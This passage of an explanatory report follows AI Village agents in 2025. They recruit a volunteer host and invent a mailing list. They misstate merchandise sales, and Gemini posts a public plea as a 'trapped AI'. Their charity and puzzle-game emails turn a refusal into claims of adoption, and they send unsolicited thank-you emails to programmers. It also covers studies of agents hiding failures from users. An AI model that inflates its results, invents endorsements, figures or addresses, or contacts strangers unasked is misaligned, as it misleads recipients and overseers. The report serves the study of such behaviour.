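In *PRIMARY HOPE*, Schiavo recounts seeing the tweet on 17 June, the day before the event, and offering to help. Fifteen minutes later, Claude 3.7 emailed her the time and the exact part of the park, told her to expect 20 to 25 people, and explained that she would read the story aloud, take votes at three points and lead a short discussion. It signed the email with its real name. The email was clear and complete as a request to a volunteer, except that the "comprehensive facilitation guide" Claude promised in it never arrived.

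When she didn't reply immediately, the agents listed her as their "PRIMARY HOPE" and, after 17 minutes, considered sending an urgent follow-up. She then wrote three times between 1:25 and 2:36 pm, but the agents' daily session had already ended. They came back online at 6 pm the next day and sent her the slides at 6:08, less than an hour before the start. By then she had decided to go to the park anyway.

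Schiavo accepted because she was curious, was free that evening, and doesn't mind public speaking. She expected most people to ignore the request as spam or fail to turn up. She also thought it would be good to have examples of humans treating a harmless request from an AI kindly and earnestly, in case people want to cooperate with AI systems later. The wording of the agents' request had little to do with her decision. The phrase "PRIMARY HOPE" filled her with dread and briefly flattered her, though she suspected the flattery was unintentional.

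She was almost a stranger, since she had only vaguely heard of the AI Village and knew nothing about the event. But she was far from a typical member of the public. She worked with Eleos AI Research, an organisation that studies whether AI systems could be conscious or deserve rights, and had contributed to its welfare evaluation of two Claude models, one of them Opus 4.

One of the people behind Lighthaven objected that facilitators from the AI safety and AI welfare communities undermined the point of the experiment, because the interesting question was whether the agents could win over people who weren't "in-the-know". The operators largely agreed, but replied that sympathetic people are a real resource, and that an agent shows some strategic ability if it works out for itself that it should approach them. That is a fair point in general, but it hardly applies to Schiavo, who responded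 to an open request from Claude 3.7. It applies better to Opus 4, which wrote to people who had already shown an interest.

In *My pitch for the AI Village*, Kokotajlo argued that the experiment was more realistic than most benchmarks because the agents could recruit humans. Schiavo's case supports him: an agent asked the public for a helper, found her within a day, and gave her instructions good enough to work from. When the agents set out to organise another event in San Francisco in June 2026, AI Digest assigned Schiavo to help them from the start.

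### Invitations and the mailing list that never existed

The agents used Twitter and a registration form to attract guests. They started tweeting about the event in grand terms before they had a venue, a website or a form. By the end of the goal, Claude 3.7's account had more than 400 followers and 100 posts, which made it the agents' best way to reach people outside the chat.

The agents had more trouble with the form. They made several versions, none of which worked for the public at first. o3 kept retyping web addresses from memory and cutting them short, so people who followed its links reached an error page. Viewers eventually taught the agents to paste addresses instead, and one person told Claude 3.7 that the form was broken. o3 also tried to set up an invitation on the events site Partiful, but got stuck when the site required it to verify a phone number by text message.

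The agents also wasted four days on a mailing list that o3 had made up. o3 told the others that the team had a list of 93 people and asked Claude 3.7 to look it up. Claude 3.7 took this as an instruction to create a file and made an empty one named "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93". All four agents then searched for the missing names. o3 reported checksums, which are codes calculated from a file's contents, for files that didn't exist. The agents kept looking even after several humans told them that the list had never existed.

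AI Digest dates the search to 3 June in its machine-written log, but its recap places the invention after the choice of the park a week later. On 13 June, Binksmith also had to tell the agents that their form had not lost any responses. He thought one agent had made the responses up and the others had copied the claim into their memories. Each agent could then find the claim in its own notes and in the others' messages, which looked like independent confirmation even though it all came from one source.

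Opus 4 tried to rebuild the list from the addresses in its mailbox and got a list of the other agents and the operators' help desk. Claude 3.7's version also included three venue contacts. o3 later added some San Francisco media outlets, which could have made the list a way to reach strangers, but the accounts mention no reply from any of the outlets.

On 16 June, two days before the event, the agents thought nobody had registered. They had spent days looking for 93 people who did not exist, and had not yet checked the responses to the form. Opus 4 then opened the responses and found eight real registrations.

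### Who came to the park

AI Digest counted 23 people in its recap and about 25 in its log, and Schiavo's estimates fall in the same range. The turnout was less than a quarter of the target but almost three times the number of registrations Opus 4 had found. It also matched the 20 to 25 guests Claude 3.7 had told Schiavo to expect.

Schiavo writes that the guests were "mostly people I knew". They included Rosie Campbell, one of her bosses at Eleos, her fiancé, and other people interested in AI safety. One guest said they had flown in from Austin, Texas, for the event. Another, who used the name imago, later wrote in the agents' chat about attending. A friend of the developers ran the stream.

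Schiavo doesn't explain how the people she knew had heard about the event. They may have come because of her, in which case the tweet asking for a host also brought in much of the audience. Or they may have seen the agents' tweets themselves, and she may have known them only because people who work on AI safety in San Francisco often know each other. The sources describe an audience already strongly interested in AI and don't identify any guest who came only for the story.

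The reading went fairly well, though one choice led to a slide that made no sense. Schiavo told the agents in the chat, and Opus 4 corrected the story while the audience waited.

Afterwards the agents tried to order food. According to the recap, a viewer suggested it, although Schiavo remembers the agents deciding to reward her with a meal. She asked for cheese pizza. The agents tried one delivery site after another, but they had no credit card and never managed to place an order. Then a man from an unconnected running group nearby offered the attendees leftover cheese pizzas. Schiavo counted three pizzas and imago counted two. The runners were more clearly strangers than anyone else there that evening, but no agent had asked them for help. Someone who knew only that the agents had tried to order cheese pizza and that it had arrived would have wrongly credited them with getting it.

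### The survey and the cake

The agents followed up with a survey and received 13 responses from an audience of 23. The survey asked about the story and who should lead the agents' team. Without looking at the responses, o3 announced that it had won. Claude 3.7 checked them and found that respondents preferred rotating the leadership, which had nine votes according to AI Digest's *Holiday* for late June.

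The agents had decided to hold a second gathering on 29 June, so they also asked people which flavours of cake they liked. In response, Schiavo offered to buy a cake, cutlery and plates, and up to $100 of other supplies. Eleos offered another $250. The question led to more help than many of the agents' direct requests, though again from people who already knew and liked them. The agents tried to book a permit for the park but didn't have the password for the booking site, and the operators' help desk took more than a day to respond. AI Digest mentions an "encore picnic" in its recap but gives no attendance figure.

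| Need | Appeal | Origin | Person reached | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venue | Eight emails | The event came from Twitter, Lighthaven probably from a viewer, and the park from the operators. The agents chose most of the other venues. | Staff of at least two venues | A quote of $7,500 and a refusal, then a public park |
| Phone call | An email to the operators | Opus 4 saw the need and Claude 3.7 made the request. The prompt supplied the address. | A viewer in the chat | An offer to call and advice to book online, but no recorded call |
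| Host | A tweet by Claude 3.7 | The operators set the need. The tweet was apparently unprompted. | Larissa Schiavo | She hosted the event |
| Host | Two emails by Opus 4 | The operators set the need. The emails were apparently unprompted. | Two people who had registered | Both agreed, but Schiavo took the role |
| Guests | Tweets and a registration form | The goal required guests. Viewers helped the agents share the form. | Mostly people Schiavo knew | Eight registrations by 16 June and 23 attendees |
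| Guests | Invitations to a 93-person mailing list | o3 made up the list, and the other agents believed it | Nobody | Four days of searching |
| Supplies for a second gathering | A survey question about cake | Apparently the agents | Schiavo and Eleos | Offers of a cake and up to $350 |

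## Recruits, customers and 300 emails after the chat closed, July to November 2025

During the fundraiser and the park event, viewers suggested so many ideas in the chat that it was hard to tell what the agents could have done on their own. To find out, the operators closed the chat to viewers in early July 2025. Over the following months, with much less help than before, the agents sold merchandise, recruited 39 people for a study and tried to send about 300 emails to charities, journalists and other strangers. Most of the emails contained false claims.

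### When and why the operators closed the chat

On 26 June the operators told four agents, Claude Opus 4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to each open a merchandise shop and compete for the highest profit. According to AI Digest's *Create your own merch store*, a log summary by Claude Sonnet 4.5, viewers began by solving CAPTCHAs for the two Claude models, which had asked politely.

The next day viewers flooded the chat with invented market news. They claimed that squirrel merchandise was up 225 per cent and that a presidential decree had subsidised Japanese bears by 35 per cent. Gemini dropped its planned design of a neural network blooming like a flower and drew a bear in the style of a Japanese woodblock print. Claude 3.7 designed a squirrel shirt.

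AI Village's *I’m Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected* is Gemini's later account of the contest, published with notes by the operators. In one note, the operators say they closed the chat to see what strategies the agents would adopt without human advice, and how well they would carry them out. Binksmith writes instead that the early agents needed hand-holding, and that more capable ones could soon act independently. His reason fits August better than July, because by July the operators had added no new model since Opus 4 in May, while GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4 all joined on 18 August, according to AI Digest's timeline.

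The operators disagree about the date as well. Tekofsky says the chat closed midway through the merchandise contest, while Binksmith says viewers were writing until August. Both can be right, because the operators closed the chat more than once. Viewers could still write on 30 June, when one called paleink worked out that Opus 4 couldn't create its shop because the name was too long. The operators probably closed the chat a few days later. On 16 July, in a message that AI Digest reproduces, Binksmith ended the contest and told the agents that viewers could write again during their holiday, and several viewers did within the hour.

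Tekofsky counts the goals from July to September as having no humans in the chat, so the operators presumably closed it again when the next goal began on 18 July. But during another holiday, from 13 to 15 August, a human found the working link to a form that the agents had failed to share for two days. That person may have been an operator. If it was a viewer, the chat closed for the last time in August, as Binksmith remembers. Either way, viewers could no longer write in the chat by 8 September, when the study began.

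Closing the chat made it easier to tell whose idea a strategy was, but the agents could still use ideas viewers had already given them. The bear on Gemini's shirt came from a prank on 27 June, but Gemini put the shirt on sale after the chat closed, about five days before the contest ended. Anyone who searched only the July chat would credit Gemini with the idea. Viewers could also still email the agents. When Claude 3.7 reported that it had contacted potential partners and built pages for its shop on Instagram and Google, a fan emailed to point out that it had done none of this.

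### Forty-four orders

A shop needs customers, so the goal required the agents to appeal to people. Opus 4 did this most energetically. It discovered Telegraph, a website where anyone can publish an article without confirming an email address, and wrote more than 25 articles there. One announced nine orders in an hour and a "mystery discount" that could end at any second. o3 went through the checkout of Opus 4's shop and published an article explaining that the 38.5 per cent discount did not exist. Opus 4 treated o3's article as more publicity.

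Claude 3.7 lowered its prices and wrote to influencers in Japan. Its emails bounced because it had sent them to influencer.jp, which wasn't a real domain. The Google ad campaign it thought it was running had never started. Reddit's automatic moderator removed everything o3 posted.

Binksmith announced the results after checking the agents' accounts with Printful, the company that produced the goods. Most of the agents had been wrong about their own sales.

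| Agent | Orders it believed it had | Actual orders | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 40 | 24 | $564 | $126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8 | 8 | $198 | $68 |
| o3 | 0 | 8 | $111 | $39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 4 | $106 | $22 |

Together the shops took $979 and made a profit of $255. Tekofsky's review of 2025 gives about $200 in sales, which matches neither total and may be a rough figure for the profit. Gemini had a shop online for the last 13 days, but according to the log summary it failed to list a single product, which is a worse error than Tekofsky's.

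The articles probably persuaded few strangers. The only buyer named in AI Digest's records, RadicalWasp, has a name like those of the chat viewers. RadicalWasp bought a shirt in size XS because the shop offered no other size, and it didn't fit. The buyer probably wanted to support the seller, as the donors to the first fundraiser did.

### Gemini's plea for help

On 9 July, Gemini 2.5 Pro published an article on Telegraph titled "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI: My Plea for Help". It wrote that catastrophic system failures had put it out of the contest and cut it off from the normal ways of asking for help. Carrigan's *Why we need a machine sociology #5* reproduces the opening, addressed to "anyone who can see this". Gemini wrote that it hoped someone from AI Digest or the AI Village community would read the article.

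Gemini was wrong about almost everything in the article. It had emailed the operators' help desk before publishing and then ignored their reply. Most of the failures were its own misclicks, though the operators concede that its terminal was faulty for a time. The next day Zak, one of the operators, found that Gemini was misusing the function that returns a button's position, and restarted its computer.

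Mark Carrigan, a sociologist, took an interest in the plea because nobody had told Gemini to write it. In *The coming deluge of desperate messages from trapped LLMs*, he asked whether it was the first well-documented case of a language model spontaneously posting a public message. It probably wasn't, since agents in the AI Village had posted on Twitter from the first day without an instruction for each post. But the plea was unusual because it asked people to rescue the agent that wrote it, while the agents' earlier public appeals had asked for donations, guests or customers, as their goals required.

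Parts of the plea can still be traced. The operators had told the agents where to write for help, so the idea that humans could repair things came from the prompt. Gemini may well have learned about Telegraph from Opus 4, which had been publishing there for days. But nobody suggests a public plea in the operators' notes or the log, and Gemini could have won the contest without one. The decision to make the plea public seems to have been unprompted, although stories about trapped machines are common in the text that models learn from.

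The article may not have led to the help, either. The operators could read Gemini's complaints in the chat and already had its email, so they might have stepped in anyway. No response from a stranger appears in Gemini's account or the operators' notes.

Tekofsky traces Gemini's despair partly to its memory. It had recorded so many supposed bugs that it expected the next misclick to be one too. A fresh copy of the same model might have just clicked again. The problem came back in 2026, when Gemini published a manifesto with "irrefutable proof" that a hostile intelligence was working against it through the system. According to AI Village's *Saving Gemini*, the operators then asked the other agents to talk to Gemini and let them take over Gemini's computer.

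### A study with nothing to compare

On 8 September the operators gave the agents two weeks to design, run and write up an experiment on human subjects. The agents decided to study how far people trust recommendations from an AI, and whether the AI's personality affects that trust. Claude Opus 4.1 planned 18 versions of the AI, each in five scenarios, which required 90 texts. It calculated that the study needed 126 participants, or seven for each version. Claude 3.7 added rooms, human researchers and time slots that did not exist.

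The agents' drafts also promised participants money, confidentiality and approval by an ethics board. Real studies usually offer these things and mention them in their consent forms, so the agents may have copied such a form, but the promises would still have misled participants. Tekofsky explains in *Research Robots* that the operators sent three messages to prevent this. They suggested a design without the promises and reminded the agents that they could recruit through Twitter, email and human helpers, whom they could ask the operators to provide.

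According to AI Digest's *Design, run and write up a human subjects experiment*, Zak told the agents on the fourth day to stop listing bugs and start on something they could carry out with a computer and an internet connection. On the ninth day, he pointed out that they were still promising confidentiality, although anyone could watch the AI Village. The agents then removed the promise and warned participants that their answers would be public. GPT-5 had meanwhile built a second survey, with false promises of payment and ethics review, but never showed it to anyone.

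Recruitment went badly on most channels. The agents couldn't get past the CAPTCHAs and confirmation emails on Discord and Hacker News, Reddit blocked their network, and Twitter had suspended some of their accounts. One human helper posted the survey on one of the eight Discord servers the agents had chosen. Opus 4.1 wrote personal emails to more than 25 professors at universities such as MIT and Stanford, but almost none of them took part. It also sent an invitation to three other AI models, Grok, Claude 3.7 and Gemini.

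Claude 3.7 did most of the successful recruiting, first with a large email campaign and then with a post on Twitter. It had made up most of the email addresses, and the operators didn't know whether an email meant for Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, had reached him. Since so few emails can have arrived, the tweet probably brought in most of the 39 participants. Many of them were probably already viewers of the AI Village, because Claude 3.7's Twitter followers were largely people who knew about the project. The participants were mainly men aged 25 to 34 with university degrees.

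On the last day, Opus 4.1 found that the results were useless. The survey had a question about the last digit of each participant's birth year, which was supposed to determine which version of the AI they would see, but nobody had built the step that showed the versions. All 39 people had filled in the same form. Tekofsky's review of 2025 describes the study as lacking a control condition, though the other conditions were missing as well.

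The review also lists the recruitment among achievements that were "almost fully autonomous", but in *Research Robots* Tekofsky writes that humans had inspired many of the agents' most effective actions, and that the channels the operators had named worked best. Tekofsky's description is closer to the log. The agents had used Twitter and email since April and might have returned to them unaided, but an operator mentioned both before they did so. The agents wrote the messages and chose the survey site themselves, and Zak paid $59 a month so that the site would accept more than ten responses. The operators had taken over some of the role that viewers played before the chat closed.

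### From Reddit to the inboxes of charities

On 20 October the agents received the goal "Reduce global poverty as much as you can". They built a benefits screener, a web page that tells people which government benefits they may be entitled to. Opus 4.1's version covered more than 15 programmes in six countries. To find users, the agents prepared a Reddit campaign for 27 October.

According to AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025), Reddit blocked the agents' network, and the human helper they had asked for did not come. On 28 October, Zak told them that there might be no helpers. Several agents tried Reddit again themselves and failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro then said they were in a "Sunk Cost Trap", sticking to a failing plan because they had already put work into it, and ordered everyone to write to charities instead.

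The Claudes that sent the emails got the strategy from another agent, Gemini. Gemini could draw on the operators' recommendation, six weeks earlier, to use email for the study, and on the week when the operators had asked the agents to give each other therapy, which had "sunk cost traps" as a theme. Nobody in the log summary tells Gemini to approach charities, so it apparently chose the recipients itself. Gemini could hardly take part in the campaign, because it couldn't get into its email and spent the next two days trying to repair it.

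By the end of 28 October the others had written to more than 50 organisations, including GiveDirectly, Oxfam and Code for America. The next morning they found some automatic replies, a few bounced messages and a refusal. They sent follow-ups with "TODAY ONLY" deadlines to charities that had received the first email less than a day before. A charity would normally need weeks to consider a tool from an unknown sender, and the agents set the deadline only because their goal was about to end.

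### How a refusal became an endorsement

The only charity to answer was Heifer International, which provides poor farmers with livestock and training. According to Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, one representative wrote to Claude Opus 4.1 and another to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and both explicitly declined. Opus 4.1 understood the refusal it received. The representative who wrote to Sonnet 4.5 said only that Heifer couldn't accept the request and that its selection procedure was complex.

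Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that because Heifer had engaged with the agents, even if only to decline politely, it must have read and reviewed the tool. This was the first error, though a small one, since somebody who turns down a tool may well have looked at it. Sonnet 4.5 then told the group chat that Heifer had declined the screener but had also "validated" it, and called this "social proof", a marketing term for evidence that other people already trust a product. The agents' follow-ups of 29 October cited Heifer in this way.

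The agents exaggerated the claim as they repeated it. Sonnet 4.5 wrote that Heifer found the tool valuable. It told GiveDirectly that Heifer had tested how fast the page loaded, and in another email it said Heifer's Senior Director had run the test. In fact, o3 had run it. Claude Haiku 4.5 claimed that Heifer had fully adopted the screener and that one or two other charities were about to. Claude 3.7 also said Heifer had adopted it, and added that Heifer saw potential in the tool for addiction recovery programmes. After dozens of emails, Opus 4.1 described the screener as "Heifer International validated and deploying globally".

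In *Shoshannah Tekofsky on how AI agents suck at personality tests*, an early 2026 interview on Thing of Things, Tekofsky compares this to the game of Telephone, in which players whisper a message from one to the next until it is unrecognisable. She recalls that "reviewed" had become "using" after about ten emails and "globally deployed" after ten more. This happens even when an agent in the AI Village is working alone, because if it exaggerates slightly in its notes, its next email starts from the exaggeration.

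This explains Haiku 4.5 and Claude 3.7 better than it explains Opus 4.1. Agents that had only seen the chat knew Sonnet 4.5's interpretation of the reply but not the reply itself, whereas Opus 4.1 had received a refusal directly. Its memory contained its own correct note that Heifer had said no alongside Sonnet 4.5's claim about social proof, and the scaffold put both into every prompt. Tekofsky calls this "doublethink", holding two contradictory beliefs without noticing. Opus 4.1 may simply have used whichever note suited the task, and the claim about social proof suited a promotional email better than the refusal did.

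Nobody corrected the agents, either. Most of their emails went to addresses that didn't exist, and the charities that did receive one didn't reply. A single complaint from Heifer might have stopped the claim, but Heifer presumably never saw what the agents were writing about it.

Some accounts of the affair repeat the mistake. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote in the log summary that Heifer "had at least reviewed the screener". The agent that first made the claim ran on the same model. In the interview, Tekofsky paraphrased the refusal from memory as "we reviewed it, but no thank you", although she wrote in her own analysis that Heifer had not reviewed anything.

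### Emails about a puzzle game

The agents' next goal led to a mass email campaign, which helps show whether the misread refusal was to blame. On 3 November the operators asked them to create a popular daily puzzle game like Wordle. They built a version of Connections, a *New York Times* game in which players sort 16 words into four groups, and spent most of the first week on technical problems. According to AI Digest's *Create a popular daily puzzle game like Wordle*, they began the email campaign on 10 November after receiving advice to stop waiting and make the game popular. The goal and the advice both called for publicity, and the agents had already used email the month before.

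This time the agents made up endorsements without any message from a charity to misread. Tekofsky found that most of the Claudes began with accurate emails but drifted from the facts after five to ten. Sonnet 4.5 was already claiming in its first emails to have followed Wanderbots, a video game channel, "for years". Opus 4.1 wrote that many teachers were using the puzzle to warm up their classes, and Claude 3.7 invented player numbers and quotations from teachers who didn't exist.

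Haiku 4.5 claimed that major healthcare organisations across the country had deployed the game. It had sent 60 emails to the wellness departments of healthcare companies and recorded all 60 as delivered. "Delivered to healthcare organisations" may have become "deployed by healthcare organisations", just as "reviewed" became "adopted", though Tekofsky doesn't trace this claim to its origin.

The delivery figures may also be too high. Haiku 4.5 had guessed its addresses by putting "wellness@" in front of each company's domain, and it counted every email that didn't bounce as delivered. Some mail servers accept messages for addresses that nobody reads. The agents also reported that 29 per cent of the healthcare emails led to a click, which would be about 17 clicks. But the game had only 25 visitors in all, and the agents attributed at most 57 per cent of the traffic, or about 14 visitors, to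 email, so the campaign brought in a handful of players at best. Repeat visits or security software that opens links automatically could explain the extra clicks.

Tekofsky counted about 300 emails that the four Claudes tried to send for the two goals. The log summaries add up to fewer, with 60 to 70 for the screener and 120 to 150 for the puzzle. Tekofsky's count is probably better because she went back to the emails themselves, while the summaries rely largely on what the agents reported and may omit some follow-ups. She also found that the Claudes had invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached a human. AI Digest afterwards told the agents not to send unsolicited emails.

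### Seven accurate emails

The other agents sent far fewer outreach emails, and o3 sent none. GPT-5 sent seven, with the same kinds of claims about Heifer and the same invented endorsements as the Claudes. Gemini 2.5 Pro also sent seven, all friendly and accurate. Tekofsky named it the most honest agent in the AI Village so far.

The comparison favours Gemini, but by less than it seems to. Most of the Claudes were still accurate in their first five to ten emails, and Gemini stopped at seven, so we don't know whether it would have stayed accurate over fifty. It was also locked out of its email for most of the charity campaign, so it had less opportunity to repeat the claim about Heifer. GPT-5 is a better comparison, since it had made things up by its seventh email and Gemini had not. That is a real difference, but seven emails each are too few to show that it would last.

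Gemini was less reliable when reporting on its own work to its operators than when writing to strangers. It blamed the software for its misclicks, and on an earlier goal it presented a crude image as a successful design for a virtual stage. Claude 3.7's record was partly the opposite. Tekofsky had considered it the most truthful agent in the AI Village until she read its emails.

### Did the agents mean to deceive anyone?

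When Tekofsky first examined the emails, she looked for what she called a "smoking gun", an agent that writes in its reasoning that it intends to lie and then does so. She found none. Claude 3.7 came closest. Its only recorded thought before it invented player numbers was that it needed growth figures to show that the game was relevant, with no mention of where it would get them.

The agents plausibly just made mistakes. The claim about Heifer grew in small steps, each agent had some reason to believe the others, and language models make things up even when doing so serves no goal. In the interview, Tekofsky said that the agents were not being dishonest as far as she could tell, and that they lacked the feedback to keep them on track.

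The direction of the mistakes counts against honest confusion, which should sometimes have made the screener look worse, for example by turning Heifer's refusal into a complaint about the screener's quality. The errors Tekofsky reports all made the agents' work look better. She notes that we would object to such falsehoods from a human whether or not they were deliberate. But the bias could have arisen without any intent to deceive. Promotional emails often mention satisfied customers, and a model that has learned to write such emails may add nonexistent customers by following the pattern.

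o3 shows how hard it can be to decide such cases. Tekofsky gave several models a fresh memory and asked them to open a Twitter account. o3 couldn't, so it made up a username and password as placeholders and reported those. She suspects that when o3 later shortens its notes, it keeps the username and loses the remark that it is fake. o3 would then know that it is making something up on the first day and sincerely believe it a week later. Whether this counts as a lie depends on which day one looks at.

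AI Digest later searched much more widely, reviewing 109,000 reasoning summaries, and found the 64 cases of stated intent. In those cases agents had reported web addresses that didn't exist and actions they had never taken. These cases overturn the earlier statement that no agent in the AI Village had been caught planning a falsehood. They don't settle the dispute over the emails, because Tekofsky still lists the invented charity partnerships among the false claims made without stated intent.

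### Why 64 in 109,000 is not a rate of lying

Dividing 64 by 109,000 gives about one case in 1,700, or 0.06 per cent, but this figure does not measure how often the agents' statements were lies.

Most of the 109,000 summaries record an agent's thoughts as it clicks a button, scrolls down a page or waits for a file to load, when it isn't telling anyone anything. If an agent takes ten steps to send one deliberately false email, it has told one lie in ten summaries. A clumsier agent that misses the "send" button 30 times takes 40 steps to send the same email, so its apparent rate of lying is only one in 40, although it is no more honest.

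The 64 cases show that agents sometimes plan to fabricate things, but they are a poor count of lies, too. The review could catch a lie only if the agent stated its intention in its reasoning and the summary included that statement. Most of the Claudes' emails, which numbered about 300, contained false claims, and on a first reading Tekofsky found no stated intention behind any of them. Some of the 64 cases may also be harmless, such as placeholders that an agent meant to replace.

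To calculate a rate of lying, we would need to know how many times an agent could have lied and be able to check whether it did each time. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) comes closer to this with a controlled test of 11 agents. The researchers made tasks impossible to complete as instructed, for instance by breaking a tool or asking the agent to download a file that wasn't available, then checked whether the agent admitted the failure. Because they had caused the failure, they knew what an honest report would look like. All 11 agents sometimes concealed the failure. They guessed, simulated results or switched to another source without saying so, and several created a fake file. However, these agents were reporting to the user who had given them the task, so a charity couldn't use even a precise rate from this test to judge how far to trust an email from an agent it has never heard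 of.

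## Unwanted thank-you emails and the objections of recipients, December 2025

In the week of Christmas 2025, AI Digest asked the agents to do random acts of kindness, and several of them spent most of the week sending thank-you emails to strangers. The emails asked for nothing, but several recipients objected. AI Digest then told the agents to stop contacting people who hadn't written to them first, which changed how the agents could look for help afterwards.

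### The goal and how the agents kept count

The kickoff message of 22 December, reproduced in AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), told ten agents to do as many acts of kindness as they could for a variety of humans by the end of the week. An act counted only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it. Binksmith also recommended that the agents try many approaches at once.

The message didn't mention emails or thanks. According to Claude Sonnet 4.5's log summary, the agents divided up the work within minutes. Claude Haiku 4.5 would thank people in the AI community, Claude Opus 4.5 would email the maintainers of open-source software, and Gemini 3 Pro would fix bugs on GitHub. The goal required contact with humans and rewarded a high number of acts, but the agents themselves seem to have decided to thank people, whom to thank and how to contact them. Tekofsky writes that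 the spam happened "without human prompting", which is right about the emails but leaves out the instruction to do as many acts as possible.

Opus 4.5 sent 11 emails on the first day and Haiku 4.5 sent 24. On the second day, Sonnet 4.5 wrote to 14 craft bloggers. The running total in the log summary was 118 "verified acts" by the end of Christmas Eve and 157 by the end of Christmas Day. It is unclear whether these totals cover all the agents or only Haiku 4.5, and elsewhere the summary has "hundreds" of emails.

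The agents called an email "verified" once they had confirmed that it was sent. Under a procedure they called Law M, they had to see Gmail's "Message sent" notice and then find the email in the Sent folder. The operators, however, had asked for confirmation that the recipient was pleased. By that standard the summary records one success, a warm reply from Laurie Blake of Caning Canada, a chair-caning business. GPT-5.2 told the staff of the Carpentries, an educational non-profit, that they needn't reply, which was considerate but made it unlikely that the email would ever count towards the goal.

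### The email to Rob Pike

Rob Pike helped create the Go programming language, the Plan 9 operating system, and UTF-8, the standard way of encoding text on the internet. *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”* (Willison, 2025) reconstructs from the public log how Pike came to receive an email from Opus 4.5.

That morning the agent had already thanked Anders Hejlsberg, a programmer at Microsoft, and Guido van Rossum, who created the programming language Python. It chose Pike third, calling him "a legendary figure" and listing his inventions. At 18:37 UTC on 25 December, it reported in the chat that it had typed his address but that its computer session had ended before it could write anything else. It had typed the subject by 18:39 and six paragraphs of thanks by 18:42. At 18:43 it announced that it had sent the email and that its Sent folder had grown from 58 messages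 to 59. It then began looking for a fourth person to thank.

The agent checked four times that the email had been sent. None of its messages that Willison reproduces address whether Pike would want to receive it.

Unlike most of the autumn emails, this one praised real work. It was signed "Claude Opus 4.5, AI Village" and ended with a notice that Pike was dealing with an AI system whose conversations were public by default. Pike still didn't welcome the email, and the disclosure caused some confusion. Willison saw people blame Anthropic, which makes the model but had nothing to do with the experiment.

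### What the recipients objected to

About four hours later, Pike posted a screenshot of the email on the social network Bluesky with an obscene message. He accused the AI industry of wrecking the planet and society, and was enraged that its "vile machines" had thanked him for striving for simpler software. Hawking writes in *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent’s Unsolicited ‘Act of Kindness’* that Pike woke up to the email on Christmas Day. But the time in his screenshot, 5:43 am, is eleven hours ahead of UTC, so for Pike it was already 26 December.

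Pike's anger had little to do with AI Digest, which had not spent the trillions he complained of, and a better email would hardly have pleased him. Van Rossum and Dan Abramov, another well-known programmer, objected to the emails themselves and wrote back to Opus 4.5. Van Rossum wrote only "Stop." Abramov told the agent that spamming people is not kind, and asked it to raise the matter with the other agents and confirm that it had.

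Rich Hickey, who created the programming language Clojure, received a similar email signed by Claude Haiku 4.5. He doesn't name the AI Village, but it was probably the source, since Haiku 4.5 was sending such emails that week. In his open letter *Thanks AI!*, Hickey warned that agents would flood the remaining channels of human communication. He wrote that people would then have to suspect every message from anyone not in the same room, and would waste time sorting out the real ones.

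The known complaints come from famous programmers, who have large audiences and often strong opinions about AI. Other recipients were less prominent. It's FOSS's *F*** You! Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious* quotes an early version of AI Digest's log summary, in which the emails went to "famous programmers", while the later version has "developers and educators". Most recipients never answered. They may have been annoyed or indifferent, or the emails may have gone to spam, so it is unknown how a typical recipient felt.

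### Willison's demand and the operators' reply

Willison thought AI Digest had drawn the wrong lesson from the roughly 300 emails sent that autumn. Tekofsky's analysis had focused on the emails' false claims. Willison replied that agents will obviously make mistakes, and that the real fault was letting them email strangers without human review. He thought only a human should decide to take up a stranger's time.

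Human review would have given someone the chance to stop the email to Pike, but it would not have met every objection. On Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, a commenter in a thread copied by the site frontpage argued that an AI cannot meaningfully thank a human, whether or not a person checks the email first. Another insisted that the three people running the project had sent the email themselves, using a tool. In a second thread, begun by suralind, the commenter habryka wrote that the email had "basically zero human involvement" and compared the agents to strange children setting up their own society. The last two views are compatible. The agents can come up with a strategy while the operators remain responsible for it, because the operators set the goal and supplied the email accounts.

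Binksmith replied to Willison on Twitter the same day, saying that the agents hadn't emailed many people until recently, so AI Digest had not yet worked out what to do about it. The agents had email accounts because AI Digest wanted to see how well they performed real tasks, such as running a shop or organising an event. He expected the time wasted to be minimal, but Pike's experience had been strongly negative and other people had reacted worse than AI Digest had predicted. AI Digest had therefore told the agents to stop. Binksmith conceded that it should probably have done this during the poverty goal, when the agents began writing to organisations.

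Hawking mocked the reply as breezy and quoted Binksmith's claim that watching how agents pursue open-ended goals is "generally valuable and important". But Binksmith admitted a mistake and changed the rules within a day. His explanation that the problem was new is less convincing, because AI Digest had published its own analysis of the autumn emails on 21 November, a month before it asked the agents to perform as many acts of kindness as possible.

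### "Just an email"

Some people thought the objections were absurd. One commenter wrote that the email "causes zero harm to anyone", and another said he got more meaningless emails from relatives. A third, dwohnitmok, supposed for the sake of argument that AI Digest's staff had sent 157 thoughtless form letters themselves. The letters asked for nothing and didn't invite a reply, so he considered them wasteful but not a reason to name and shame everybody who worked there.

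The small amount of time involved supports this side. If 157 people each spent a minute on an email, they spent a little over two and a half hours in total, and most of them probably spent less than a minute.

Dwohnitmok also recalled that Pike had once done something similar. Language Log's *From Mark V. Shaney to AI Village, and beyond* (2026) describes how, in the 1980s, Pike designed a program that posted under the name Mark V. Shaney in a newsgroup for single people. The program chose each word from those that had followed the previous two words in other people's posts. Many readers thought the author was human. Pike may have been inconsistent, but that doesn't make his complaint wrong. Mark V. Shaney fooled people, which Opus 4.5 didn't try to do, but it posted in a public group instead of writing to anyone's private inbox.

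The time lost to one campaign is also a poor guide to how much would be lost if many people did the same. In *Laying it on thick*, Sloan (2026) reported a sharp increase in emails that looked as if someone had asked an agent to find 500 writers and YouTubers and send each a customised promotion. An agent can write such emails for almost nothing, but each recipient still has to read enough to recognise them. The unwanted thank-you emails were a small part of this problem, and every other sender could also argue that a single email is trivial.

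### Does contacting strangers require their consent?

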